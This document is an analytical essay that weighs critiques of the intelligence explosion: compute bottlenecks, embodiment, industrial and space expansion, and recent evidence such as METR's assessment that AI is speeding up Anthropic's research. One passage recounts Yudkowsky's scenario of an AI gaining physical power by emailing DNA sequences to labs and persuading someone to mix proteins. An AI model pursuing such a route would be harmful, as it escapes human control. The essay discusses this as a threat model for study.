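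That result depends partly on the scale, as Ord's example of chess ratings showed. Thorstad invites his critics to propose a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially, and to explain why that measure matters. Defenders can also reply that the labour explosion Ord described needs only more copies of an AI researcher, not cleverer ones.

A commenter on *Rebooting the singularity* doubted that copies would contribute as much as human researchers, who bring different ideas and training. In a company staffed by copies of one engineer, everyone would have the same blind spots. The reply was that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company hiring more and more people also has to accept less talented ones.

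This disagreement matters because the central estimate of r for software, which is based on research by people, is 1.2, only slightly above 1. At that value, each doubling of performance takes about 1.8 times as much research as the last, so progress accelerates only if doubling the number of copies is worth at least 1.8 times as many human researchers. A modest amount of groupthink among the copies would stop the acceleration. But if additional copies contribute about as much as additional human researchers, Thorstad's point about intelligence and hardware would not prevent a large increase in the number of AI researchers, even if none became more intelligent.

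### When thinking cannot replace experiments

Even a very large number of AI researchers might be limited by a step they can't speed up. Thorstad notes that if a process has ten equally long parts and engineers can speed up only nine, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster.

Suppose an AI project needs nine weeks of thinking and programming, then one week of experiments on a fixed stock of chips. If AI does the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the project takes 1.09 weeks, which is about nine times faster. That would be a dramatic increase in the pace of AI research, but speeding up the researchers further would achieve almost nothing, because the project would still take a week even if their work took no time.

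Diminishing returns make the problem worse. Once experiments limit the pace of research, better AI can no longer speed it up. With r at 1.2, each doubling of performance still takes about 1.8 times as much research as the last, so it would also take about 1.8 times as long, and progress would slow after the initial explosion.

In the example, researchers cannot save computing time by thinking harder. In practice they can, by designing better experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses a formula from economics that allows for this:

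Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of research, K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking, all set to 1 at the start. The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, more thinking helps less and less, and a fixed supply of computing power caps the speed of research. The table shows how much faster research becomes when thinking increases and computing power stays fixed.

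| Amount of thinking | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Economists' estimates of ρ, which measures how easily workers and machinery can replace each other, run from about −1.2 to −0.15 in other industries. Epoch AI has cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to about −0.4. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make the research only about six times faster.

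Forethought doubts that such estimates apply. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to machinery varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but Forethought is right that the economic data provide little information about exceptional talent.

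Forethought also argues that researchers need experiments rather than computing power as such. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as a company's biggest systems, which keep growing. Forethought replies that such experiments became scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If these large experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought thinks it did not.

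In a discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* on the Alignment Forum, a commenter questioned the starting point of the calculation. He imagined a world with all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, a slow thinker called Bob. People there could use the same formula to argue that billions of superintelligences would be only a few times faster than Bob. An ordinary AI company would presumably exceed that limit, so the limit depends on whether labour or computing power is the scarcer input today.

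Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case shortages of computing power would have little effect early in an explosion but could stop it later. It puts the chance of a software explosion despite such shortages at 10 to 40 per cent, defining an explosion as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective compute for training AI within a year on existing hardware. Forethought bases its guess about ρ mainly on its judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below about 30 times today's speed is implausible. It acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower ceiling.

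In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how easily chips can replace researchers' work. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If chips can easily replace researchers' work, companies should respond by buying many more chips per employee. Whitfill and Wu expressed the result as an elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input replaces the other easily and below 1 when it does not.

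Whitfill and Wu's simpler model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that thinking and computing power substitute well for each other. But AI systems also grew over the decade, so an experiment close to full size became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. When they accounted for this, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, more thinking would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

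The 27 yearly observations in the data cannot show which of these results is correct. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used to train its models, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption also holds the number of full-size experiments constant, so the study can't test Forethought's claim that such experiments became scarcer.

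Whitfill and Wu show that if thinking can readily replace computing power, a software explosion is possible as long as r is above 1. If it can't, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider implausible. So if experiments are irreplaceable, defenders must give up the idea of an explosion on existing chips, though they could still expect one that also involves designing and making more chips. If thinking can replace most experiments, sceptics can no longer use the bottleneck as a separate objection and have to argue that r is too low.

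Making more chips is subject to the physical constraints Thorstad lists. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed circuits can overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. New mines, factories and power supplies also take time to build, which critics who focus on the physical world emphasize much more than Thorstad does. He expected the end of Moore's law to show how such constraints slow technology, but the performance of AI chips per dollar has kept growing. His claim that finding a way around a limit takes time is better supported.

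### A trilemma about the word itself

A 2023 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* presents a trilemma against the concept of a singularity. It argues that the word must have a literal meaning, a metaphorical meaning or no meaning, and that each option is bad for people who say a singularity is coming soon.

The literal meaning of "singularity" is the mathematical one, and the author's examples include water spiralling down a drain. The water's speed is roughly a constant divided by its distance from the centre, so the formula gives an infinite speed at the centre. No water moves infinitely fast, because the formula stops working near that point. The author concludes that a literal technological singularity would likewise be an artefact of mathematics.

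This is a good argument against infinite intelligence, but few defenders now forecast that. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60 per cent that an explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would squeeze in more than ten. And water does speed up as it approaches the drain, so a formula that fails at the centre can still be accurate before that point.

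One critic argues that if the singularity is a metaphor for enormous change, the data do not support it over the alternatives. Records of computing and other technology fit exponential growth, but they fit the early part of a logistic curve equally well. The critic prefers the logistic curve because natural growth always levels off, and thinks exempting technology would be special pleading. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term historical trends, takes a similar view of growth curves that reach infinity between 2027 and 2029. He interprets that point as the time when acceleration gives way to a slowdown.

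Data that fit both curves are a serious problem for anyone who forecasts a singularity by extending a trend, but they don't establish that growth is about to slow either. The claim that everything levels off leaves the timing open, and a ceiling a thousand times above the present level would hardly delay an explosion in the basic model. The author also assumes that defenders have no other argument as influential as past acceleration. Good's argument depends on machines designing better machines, so it could be right even if Kurzweil's curves proved nothing.

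The remaining option is that the word means nothing, in which case no evidence could count against a singularity and the claim that one is coming is pseudoscience. This is a reasonable complaint about someone who announces a singularity without defining it, but it does not apply to Thorstad's definition or to Forethought's 100,000-fold increase within a year. In the forum discussion of Thorstad's paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested another test: whether the world economy grows more than tenfold in a decade. Each of these claims could turn out to be false. The author recommends abandoning the concept, but accepts that machines may still surpass human intelligence. Abandoning it would leave open the question of whether AI research can speed itself up.

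## The criticism that singularity writing neglects physical and spatial expansion

Thorstad and the economists argue with singularity writers about how fast machine intelligence could grow. Other critics think these writers concentrate too much on intelligence. Some complain that singularity writers treat intelligence as if it needed no body or surroundings. Others complain that they pay little attention to mines, factories and power stations, or that they leave out expansion into space. One of these criticisms may apply to a writer even if the others don't.

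### Can a mind improve itself in isolation?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen made the complaint about bodies in "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out", a 2012 reply to Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested, as a precaution, that people first create AI inside a simulated world cut off from ours and study how it behaved there. Heylighen denied that a system closed off in this way could become more intelligent than humans.

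He started from the view, common in parts of cognitive science, that thinking depends on a constant exchange with the world. Someone catching a ball, for example, watches it and adjusts their run as new information arrives through their eyes and muscles, rather than working out its whole flight in advance. People also rely on tools, notes and one another for much of their thinking. On this view, an isolated machine would have only the information its designers had given it. It could rearrange that information forever without finding out which parts were wrong, and any successor it designed would start with the same mistakes.

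Heylighen still thought superhuman intelligence was possible. He expected it to emerge from a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. This is close to Vinge's idea that superhuman intelligence could arise from computer networks, so Heylighen's objection does not apply to that part of Vinge's argument.

A machine can also sometimes improve in isolation. AlphaGo Zero, a program built by DeepMind, became better than any human at the board game Go by playing only against itself. Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* notes that the program ran 1,600 simulations per move during training and kept improving when it could run many more. It could learn this way because its designers knew all the rules of Go. Nobody knows all the rules that govern a living cell or a new way of making chips, so a machine working on either has to run experiments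 and wait for the results. Heylighen's argument is therefore strong for medicine and engineering but weak for mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof by itself. AI research is somewhere in between, because it needs experiments but can run most of them on chips.

Chalmers could also drop the isolation, which was only a safety measure. His premises apply equally to a machine with cameras, robot arms and an internet connection.

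The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a stronger claim on his blog, The Technium. He thought an AI without some physical form would never understand cause and effect, and pointed out that toddlers understood gravity when no AI did. The body he had in mind could be spread over many machines with thousands of sensors. Kelly called his position a minority view, and language models have since weakened it. They learned mostly from text, yet they can answer everyday questions about what falls, what breaks and why. However, people with bodies wrote that text, so the models may have acquired some physical experience second-hand.

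In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) blames the neglect of bodies on computationalism, the theory that the mind is a computer. He thinks the theory treats intelligence as an "unembodied mathematical construct", despite strong evidence that intelligence is an evolved biological phenomenon. But a person can believe that thinking is computation and that the computer needs eyes and hands to learn anything useful. Computationalism implies that a mind could run on a chip, but it doesn't imply that a mind could develop there without a body.

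The roboticist Hans Moravec held nearly the opposite view of how intelligence develops from the one critics attribute to singularity writers. He expected machines to become intelligent by way of robots, and he is known for observing that adult reasoning is easy for computers compared with the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He can seem the clearest offender because in 1988 he defined a person as a pattern and process, with everything else "mere jelly", a definition Victoria Lorrimar quotes in an article on mind uploading for *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. Moravec was explaining what would have to survive if someone moved their mind into a machine, and the process he wanted to preserve went on in his "head and body".

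Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also expects a singularity, took the middle position and proposed combining embodied and unembodied methods of building AI. In *Post-Embodied AI* (2004), he wrote that infants learn to think largely by learning to use their bodies, and that even our abstract ideas are full of metaphors from perception and action.

Heylighen's criticism applies to Chalmers's isolated test world, but few singularity writers made isolation part of their theory. It applies better to some of the mathematics, since Solomonoff's calculation and the basic model of self-improvement both leave out the outside world and the time that world takes to respond.

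### Factories as an afterthought

The complaint about factories also comes from people who take the intelligence explosion seriously. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar write that most analysis so far has concerned cognitive capabilities, although physical capabilities could also increase rapidly. In the version posted for forum readers, they say this possibility has had "remarkably little attention". Davidson also worked on Forethought's estimates of a software explosion, so he is partly criticizing his own field.

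In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why the industrial explosion gets about 1 per cent of the attention that the intelligence explosion gets. That figure is a rough impression, and recent writing is less lopsided. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) spends about eleven pages on progress in AI capabilities, four on faster technological progress in general and four on the industrial explosion.

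The neglect is odd given that Forethought's researchers rated the chip production loop as more likely than the software loop to accelerate AI progress by itself. In the podcast, Davidson and MacAskill also explain why they think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

One argument for this criticism is that physical production can grow without new discoveries. Suppose a set of robots and machines can mine, refine and assemble everything needed for a second set like itself. When the second set is finished, production has doubled. The two sets can then build two more in the same time, as long as ore, land and energy last. Software can't double its performance through repetition, because each improvement needs a new idea, and ideas get harder to find. The argument over whether r is above 1 therefore doesn't apply to this kind of physical growth.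 But it needs robots that can do every job in the chain, and even a few jobs that still needed people would slow the whole process down.

Singularity writers probably neglect physical expansion partly because of the timescales they expect. A writer who expects software to improve a millionfold within months may see factories as a problem for the superintelligence to solve later. Singularity writers also tend to come from computing and philosophy, so they know more about algorithms than about manufacturing.

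Earlier singularity writers discussed production, but they tended to imagine kinds that needed very little industry. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularized the idea of molecular machines that could assemble almost anything, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. Kurzweil made this kind of nanotechnology one of the main parts of his singularity. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky described how an AI might gain physical power quickly. It would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuade someone to mix the resulting proteins, which would assemble into the first tiny machines.

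Davidson and Hadshar put the stages in a different order. In their account, AI first directs human workers on what to build and how. Robots then replace the workers, so factories can copy themselves without human labour. Manufacturing with atomic precision comes only in the third stage.

The dispute is therefore over whether a superintelligence could go almost directly to nanotechnology. If it could, a singularity writer hardly needs to mention mines or power stations. If it couldn't, its designs would take years of ordinary construction to affect the world. Yudkowsky's scenario helps show that an AI would not need an army of robots to be dangerous, but it is one speculative path that depends on solving several open problems, and it doesn't show how an entire economy would grow.

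The complaint about production applies best to Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, because they predict that the physical world will change quickly. It is less fair to Good and Chalmers, whose main conclusions concern the level of intelligence machines reach. Other writers have begun to address production. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US data on what industries buy from one another to estimate that physical output would double roughly every year in a fully automated economy.

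### Nielsen and the futures without space

In an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, J. N. Nielsen, who writes about space exploration and the future of civilization, argues that expansion into space could lead to a future "that dwarfs all other possible futures". He thinks futurists' blindness to this possibility makes futurism "so consistently disappointing".

Nielsen criticized futurism in general, not singularity writers in particular. His main evidence is a survey of large institutions' reports, none of which is about the singularity.

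| Institution | Scenarios | What it says about space |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation (2010) | Four, depending on how closely the world aligns politically and economically and how well it adapts | Nothing |
| Tellus Institute | Six: two better than today, two similar and two worse | A few brief mentions, in a hopeful light |
| Arup, an engineering consultancy | Four, depending on whether society and the living environment improve | Mining in space, in the worst scenario only |
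| US National Intelligence Council (2012) | Several "alternative worlds" for 2030 | Scattered mentions, often of war |

Nielsen points out that when these institutions mention space, they mostly treat it as a place to mine or fight. In Arup's worst scenario, people mine space and the deep seabed because they have exhausted the resources on land. Nielsen credits the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with taking space exploration more seriously.

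The survey shows that space is missing from these reports, but this is a weaker criticism than it sounds because they mostly look only twenty to forty years ahead. The Rockefeller Foundation's report is also about technology in international development, where space settlement would be a strange subject. Nielsen accepts that a whole civilization is unlikely to change its character within thirty years. He also says that individual futurists who write about little except space are easy to find, but he leaves them out to focus on scenarios of more general interest. The survey is therefore good evidence of how institutional planners think, but it provides very little evidence about futurist writing as a whole.

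### What a civilization is for

Nielsen's criticism of singularity scenarios comes from his theory of civilization. He describes a civilization as an economy and a set of ideas held together by a "central project", a purpose that enough people share to organize their efforts around it. He thinks the central project of the modern West is the Enlightenment, which he understands broadly as the pursuit of human flourishing.

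He then imagines six future civilizations, whose central projects are the Enlightenment, science, environmentalism, traditionalism, virtualization and cities. Each might go into space for its own reasons. A scientific civilization would go to do research, and an environmentalist one might go to watch over Earth or to protect other worlds from development. A traditionalist civilization might send heroic missions to prove that its way of life is superior.

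Nielsen puts the singularity under virtualization, in which a civilization's central project would be computation and virtual worlds. The same category includes human enhancement and John Smart's transcension hypothesis, which proposes that advanced civilizations turn to ever denser computation instead of spreading out. Nielsen calls these scenarios "mostly inwardly focused", because people who can explore endless artificial worlds may lose interest in the real one.

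In an earlier essay for the same website, *The Role of Spacefaring in Spacefaring Civilizations*, Nielsen explained how a civilization could be "indifferently spacefaring", traveling in space without caring much about it and treating rockets much as we treat container ships. The world economy would stop without cargo ships, yet only about 1.6 million people work on those that trade internationally, roughly one in every 4,600 people alive. Hardly anyone would call seafaring the purpose of modern civilization. The software industry employs similarly few people directly but has far more influence over politics and daily life than shipping does.

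The distinction is useful, though the theory behind it is hard to test. Nielsen admits that the central project of a complex civilization is very hard to identify, and he assumes without argument that the West's is the Enlightenment. Even if the theory is right, a civilization's purpose doesn't determine how far it expands. Ships travel all over the world, for example, though few people regard seafaring as their purpose in life.

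Nielsen cares about purpose because he thinks humanity might stagnate or collapse before it has a self-sustaining settlement off Earth, and then remain on one planet until it dies out. But he doesn't expect the whole world to share a single purpose. He thinks the most likely future is one where many civilizations exist side by side and only a few of them pursue spaceflight. One of those few could break away and settle space even if all its neighbours preferred virtual worlds.

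### Even virtual worlds need power

Nielsen's own discussion of virtual civilizations weakens the contrast between turning inward and expanding outward. He points out that they would have to obtain enormous amounts of energy and get rid of the resulting heat. Both would be easier in space, where solar panels can work without interruption by night and computers can radiate heat away from the planet.

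Basic physics shows how serious the heat problem could become. Almost all the energy that a computer uses ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while people use about 20 terawatts of energy. (A terawatt is a trillion watts.) Because the power that a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, the new temperature is roughly

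T = 255 × (1 + h)^(1/4),

where T is in kelvins, 255 is the average temperature at which Earth now radiates, and h is the extra heat as a fraction of the sunlight absorbed.

If fusion reactors on Earth supplied 12,000 terawatts, 600 times present energy use, h would be 0.1 and the planet would warm by about 6 degrees, even without any greenhouse gases from the reactors. If energy use doubled every year, as AI Frontiers expects physical output to do, it would reach that level in a little over nine years. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight they use, but they can't collect more than reaches the surface. Beaming power down from satellites would add heat much as a reactor does, so very large growth in computing would eventually require putting the computers in space too.

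A society that wanted only better virtual worlds could therefore end up building more in space than a society of explorers. Nielsen makes a similar point about the most extreme scenarios, such as shells of solar collectors around a star, which would take a great deal of construction. Alternatively, he suggests, a fully virtual civilization might not care about life on its home planet, so it could let the planet overheat or even strip away the atmosphere.

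He also thinks people might later use this infrastructure for other purposes. A solar power network built for computers could serve settlers if some people had kept their biological bodies and still wanted to travel.

### What singularity writers say about space

Kurzweil includes expansion into space in his account of the singularity. His 2005 book divides the history of the universe into six epochs, the first five running from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology to the merger of humans with machines. In the sixth, "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganizes the matter and energy it reaches into computers, at a speed limited only by how fast signals or machines can travel. Similar ambitions appeared in popular writing about machine intelligence. Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe* (2010), a magazine article, told readers to expect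 a machine consciousness that could "manipulate time and space".

Moravec expected intelligent machines to become smaller and to spread through space as part of the same process. In *The Age of Robots*, he predicted that they would work at an "ever faster, ever smaller scale" until they had turned physical nature into thought. That conversion would require a great deal of matter. His 1999 book *Robot* describes robot industries leaving Earth and intelligence then spreading outward at close to the speed of light.

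Vinge's position is mixed. He called for settlements off Earth in his talk about futures without a singularity. Centauri Dreams reports that he also wanted more effort in those futures to go into cheaper ways of reaching space. But in his 1993 essay, he wrote that even interplanetary empires now seemed "a Posthuman domain", which suggests that superhuman minds might build them.

Bostrom gives space more weight than almost anyone else in this debate. According to Grba, Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risks lists failure to spread beyond Earth among the disasters that would prevent humanity from fulfilling its potential. Bostrom's own definition covers outcomes that destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically" limit its potential, so a delay in leaving the planet would not qualify. In *Superintelligence*, he estimated that self-copying probes travelling at half the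 speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range.

The claim that singularity writers leave out space is therefore wrong about three of the best known. Chalmers does leave it out of his argument, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Nielsen could accept all this and still defend his classification. For Kurzweil and Moravec, distant matter is mainly raw material for computing. Their machines would go to other stars to get more of it, which is what Nielsen means by indifferent spacefaring. He made the same point about the physicist Freeman Dyson, who treated spaceflight only as a means to an end when he proposed taking planets apart to build structures around a star. So Nielsen is right that singularity writers rarely value exploration or settlement for its own sake, but they don't ignore expansion.

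Singularity writing usually omits the stage between the first superhuman computer and the first interstellar probe. Someone has to launch the first machines, find usable ore and keep the machines running without spare parts from Earth. Forethought has started to discuss this stage. In a 2026 episode announced in *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also discuss the advantages of being first to industrialize the solar system, such as claiming scarce orbital slots, getting more practice with space robots and using material already in space.

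Nielsen also wrote about bodies in "The Embodiment Imperative for Post-Biological Intelligence", a 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Grand Strategy*.

### Becker's opposite complaint

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, thinks this literature promises far too much expansion. His 2025 book *More Everything Forever* criticizes Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other thinkers, as well as the technology billionaires Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. He regards superintelligent machines, eternal life and settlements across the galaxy as parts of a single ideology, which holds that technology will solve every problem and growth will never have to stop. He argues that the science behind it is weak and that it gives very rich people an excuse to neglect present problems.

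Becker's best-known examples concern Mars. It has almost no air, its soil is poisonous, and its surface gets far more radiation than Earth's. He argues that even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would be a better place to live. This is a serious objection to Musk's plan to use Mars as a refuge. It matters less for Kurzweil, Moravec and Bostrom, who mostly expect machines to do the travelling. Robots don't need air, though they still need energy, repairs and protection from radiation.

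Becker's argument against endless growth applies to all of them. Bezos has said that people must move into space because growing energy use will eventually reach the limits of Earth. Becker replies that exponential growth would soon use up the new resources as well. At 3 per cent growth a year, energy use would rise from 20 terawatts to the entire output of the Sun in a little over a thousand years.

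Expanding to other stars would not sustain exponential growth. A civilization that spreads in every direction at the speed of light, the fastest possible rate, can reach a volume proportional to t^3, where t is the number of years since it set out. If stars are spread evenly, its resources grow by about 300/t per cent a year, which is 3 per cent after a century but only 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. To keep growing exponentially, it would have to get more and more out of the matter it already had, which can't go on forever either.

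The argument that physical limits must eventually stop growth refutes anyone who literally promises endless growth. Bostrom's case doesn't depend on such a promise, because he argues that even a finite number of stars could support an enormous number of lives. Kurzweil also accepted a physical limit to computing. Becker can still object that both writers base large moral and practical conclusions on engineering that nobody has attempted, such as a probe that can cross interstellar space and copy itself using whatever materials it finds.

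Becker and the critics who complain of neglect can both be right, because a writer can promise expansion to the stars and still say almost nothing about how to get there. Kurzweil and Moravec are open to both criticisms. They wrote at length about the power of future computers and the fate of the universe, and much less about the mines, launch sites and power supplies that would have to come in between. Good and Chalmers promised no galactic expansion, so Becker's criticism of it does not apply to their arguments. Forethought's researchers have gone furthest towards describing the missing steps, which makes them less open to the charge of neglect but gives a critic like Becker more specific claims to attack.

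## Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Good, Chalmers and Thorstad had to argue about self-improving machines largely in theory. AI companies now use their own systems to build the next ones, so part of the argument can now be tested by measurement. Showing that an intelligence explosion is under way would require evidence that AI does real research, that this research makes AI improve faster, and that the gains compound. None of these guarantees the next. Even if AI writes all of a company's code, slow experiments may still delay progress. A new tool can also double a company's pace once without leading to further speedups.

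### What AI does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures about the company's own work. Claude, its AI system, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

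Other tests come closer to research. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so a 52-fold gain here does not mean Anthropic can train its real systems 52 times faster.

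In another project, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker AI can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

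Anthropic also tested its models' judgement, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour while investigating a problem with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had done badly. On 127 others, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

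In September Anthropic published a broader figure, reporting that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings too, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from a change in the work and how much from the way the models rate it.

### Two rejected papers

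Most tests of AI research use problems that a computer can score, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used problems that need human graders. The study took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how people can control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and time on rented chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

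The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators who made forecasts were too pessimistic about this work, because they expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the graders gave the two papers scores of two and one out of six, which were both clear rejections.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. In the work on personas, the agent planned to try three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no working signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults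 as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on a repeat of one project, so the failures don't seem limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run the test on newer models.

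How much these failures matter depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that great new ideas arrive years apart, and that researchers spend the time between them making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude now does very well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies requires open-ended judgement. Their results are strong evidence that the AI of mid-2026 could not run such research by itself, but they don't show whether it could greatly speed up the people who do.

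### Has progress become faster?

METR, a research organization in Berkeley that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of time horizons. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists them for the leading model of each year. The figure was about 30 seconds of human working time in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026.

From 2022 to 2025 the horizon grew eight- to tenfold each year, doubling about every four months. Anthropic contrasts this with an earlier doubling time of seven months and concludes that progress is accelerating. But Clark's figures suggest that the faster pace had begun by 2023, well before AI wrote much of any company's code. The figures since then fit ordinary exponential growth, so they provide little evidence that AI's help has raised the pace.

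Time horizons are also becoming less useful as a measure, because once a model completes nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which is about the most its current tasks can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that this problem was getting worse.

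The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this difficulty by combining the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes its unreleased models. The most important evidence so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is based on that version.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times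 as fast.

The table compares this estimate with others.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
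| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5, in September | At least 1.5 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure it got from all developers' models. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

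The case for a lasting acceleration relies heavily on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further weaknesses that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case Anthropic has partly returned to a normal pace.

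### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Companies can also progress faster because they hire more people, buy more chips or have a good idea. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed in a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone has raised the pace of progress about 1.7-fold.

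Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

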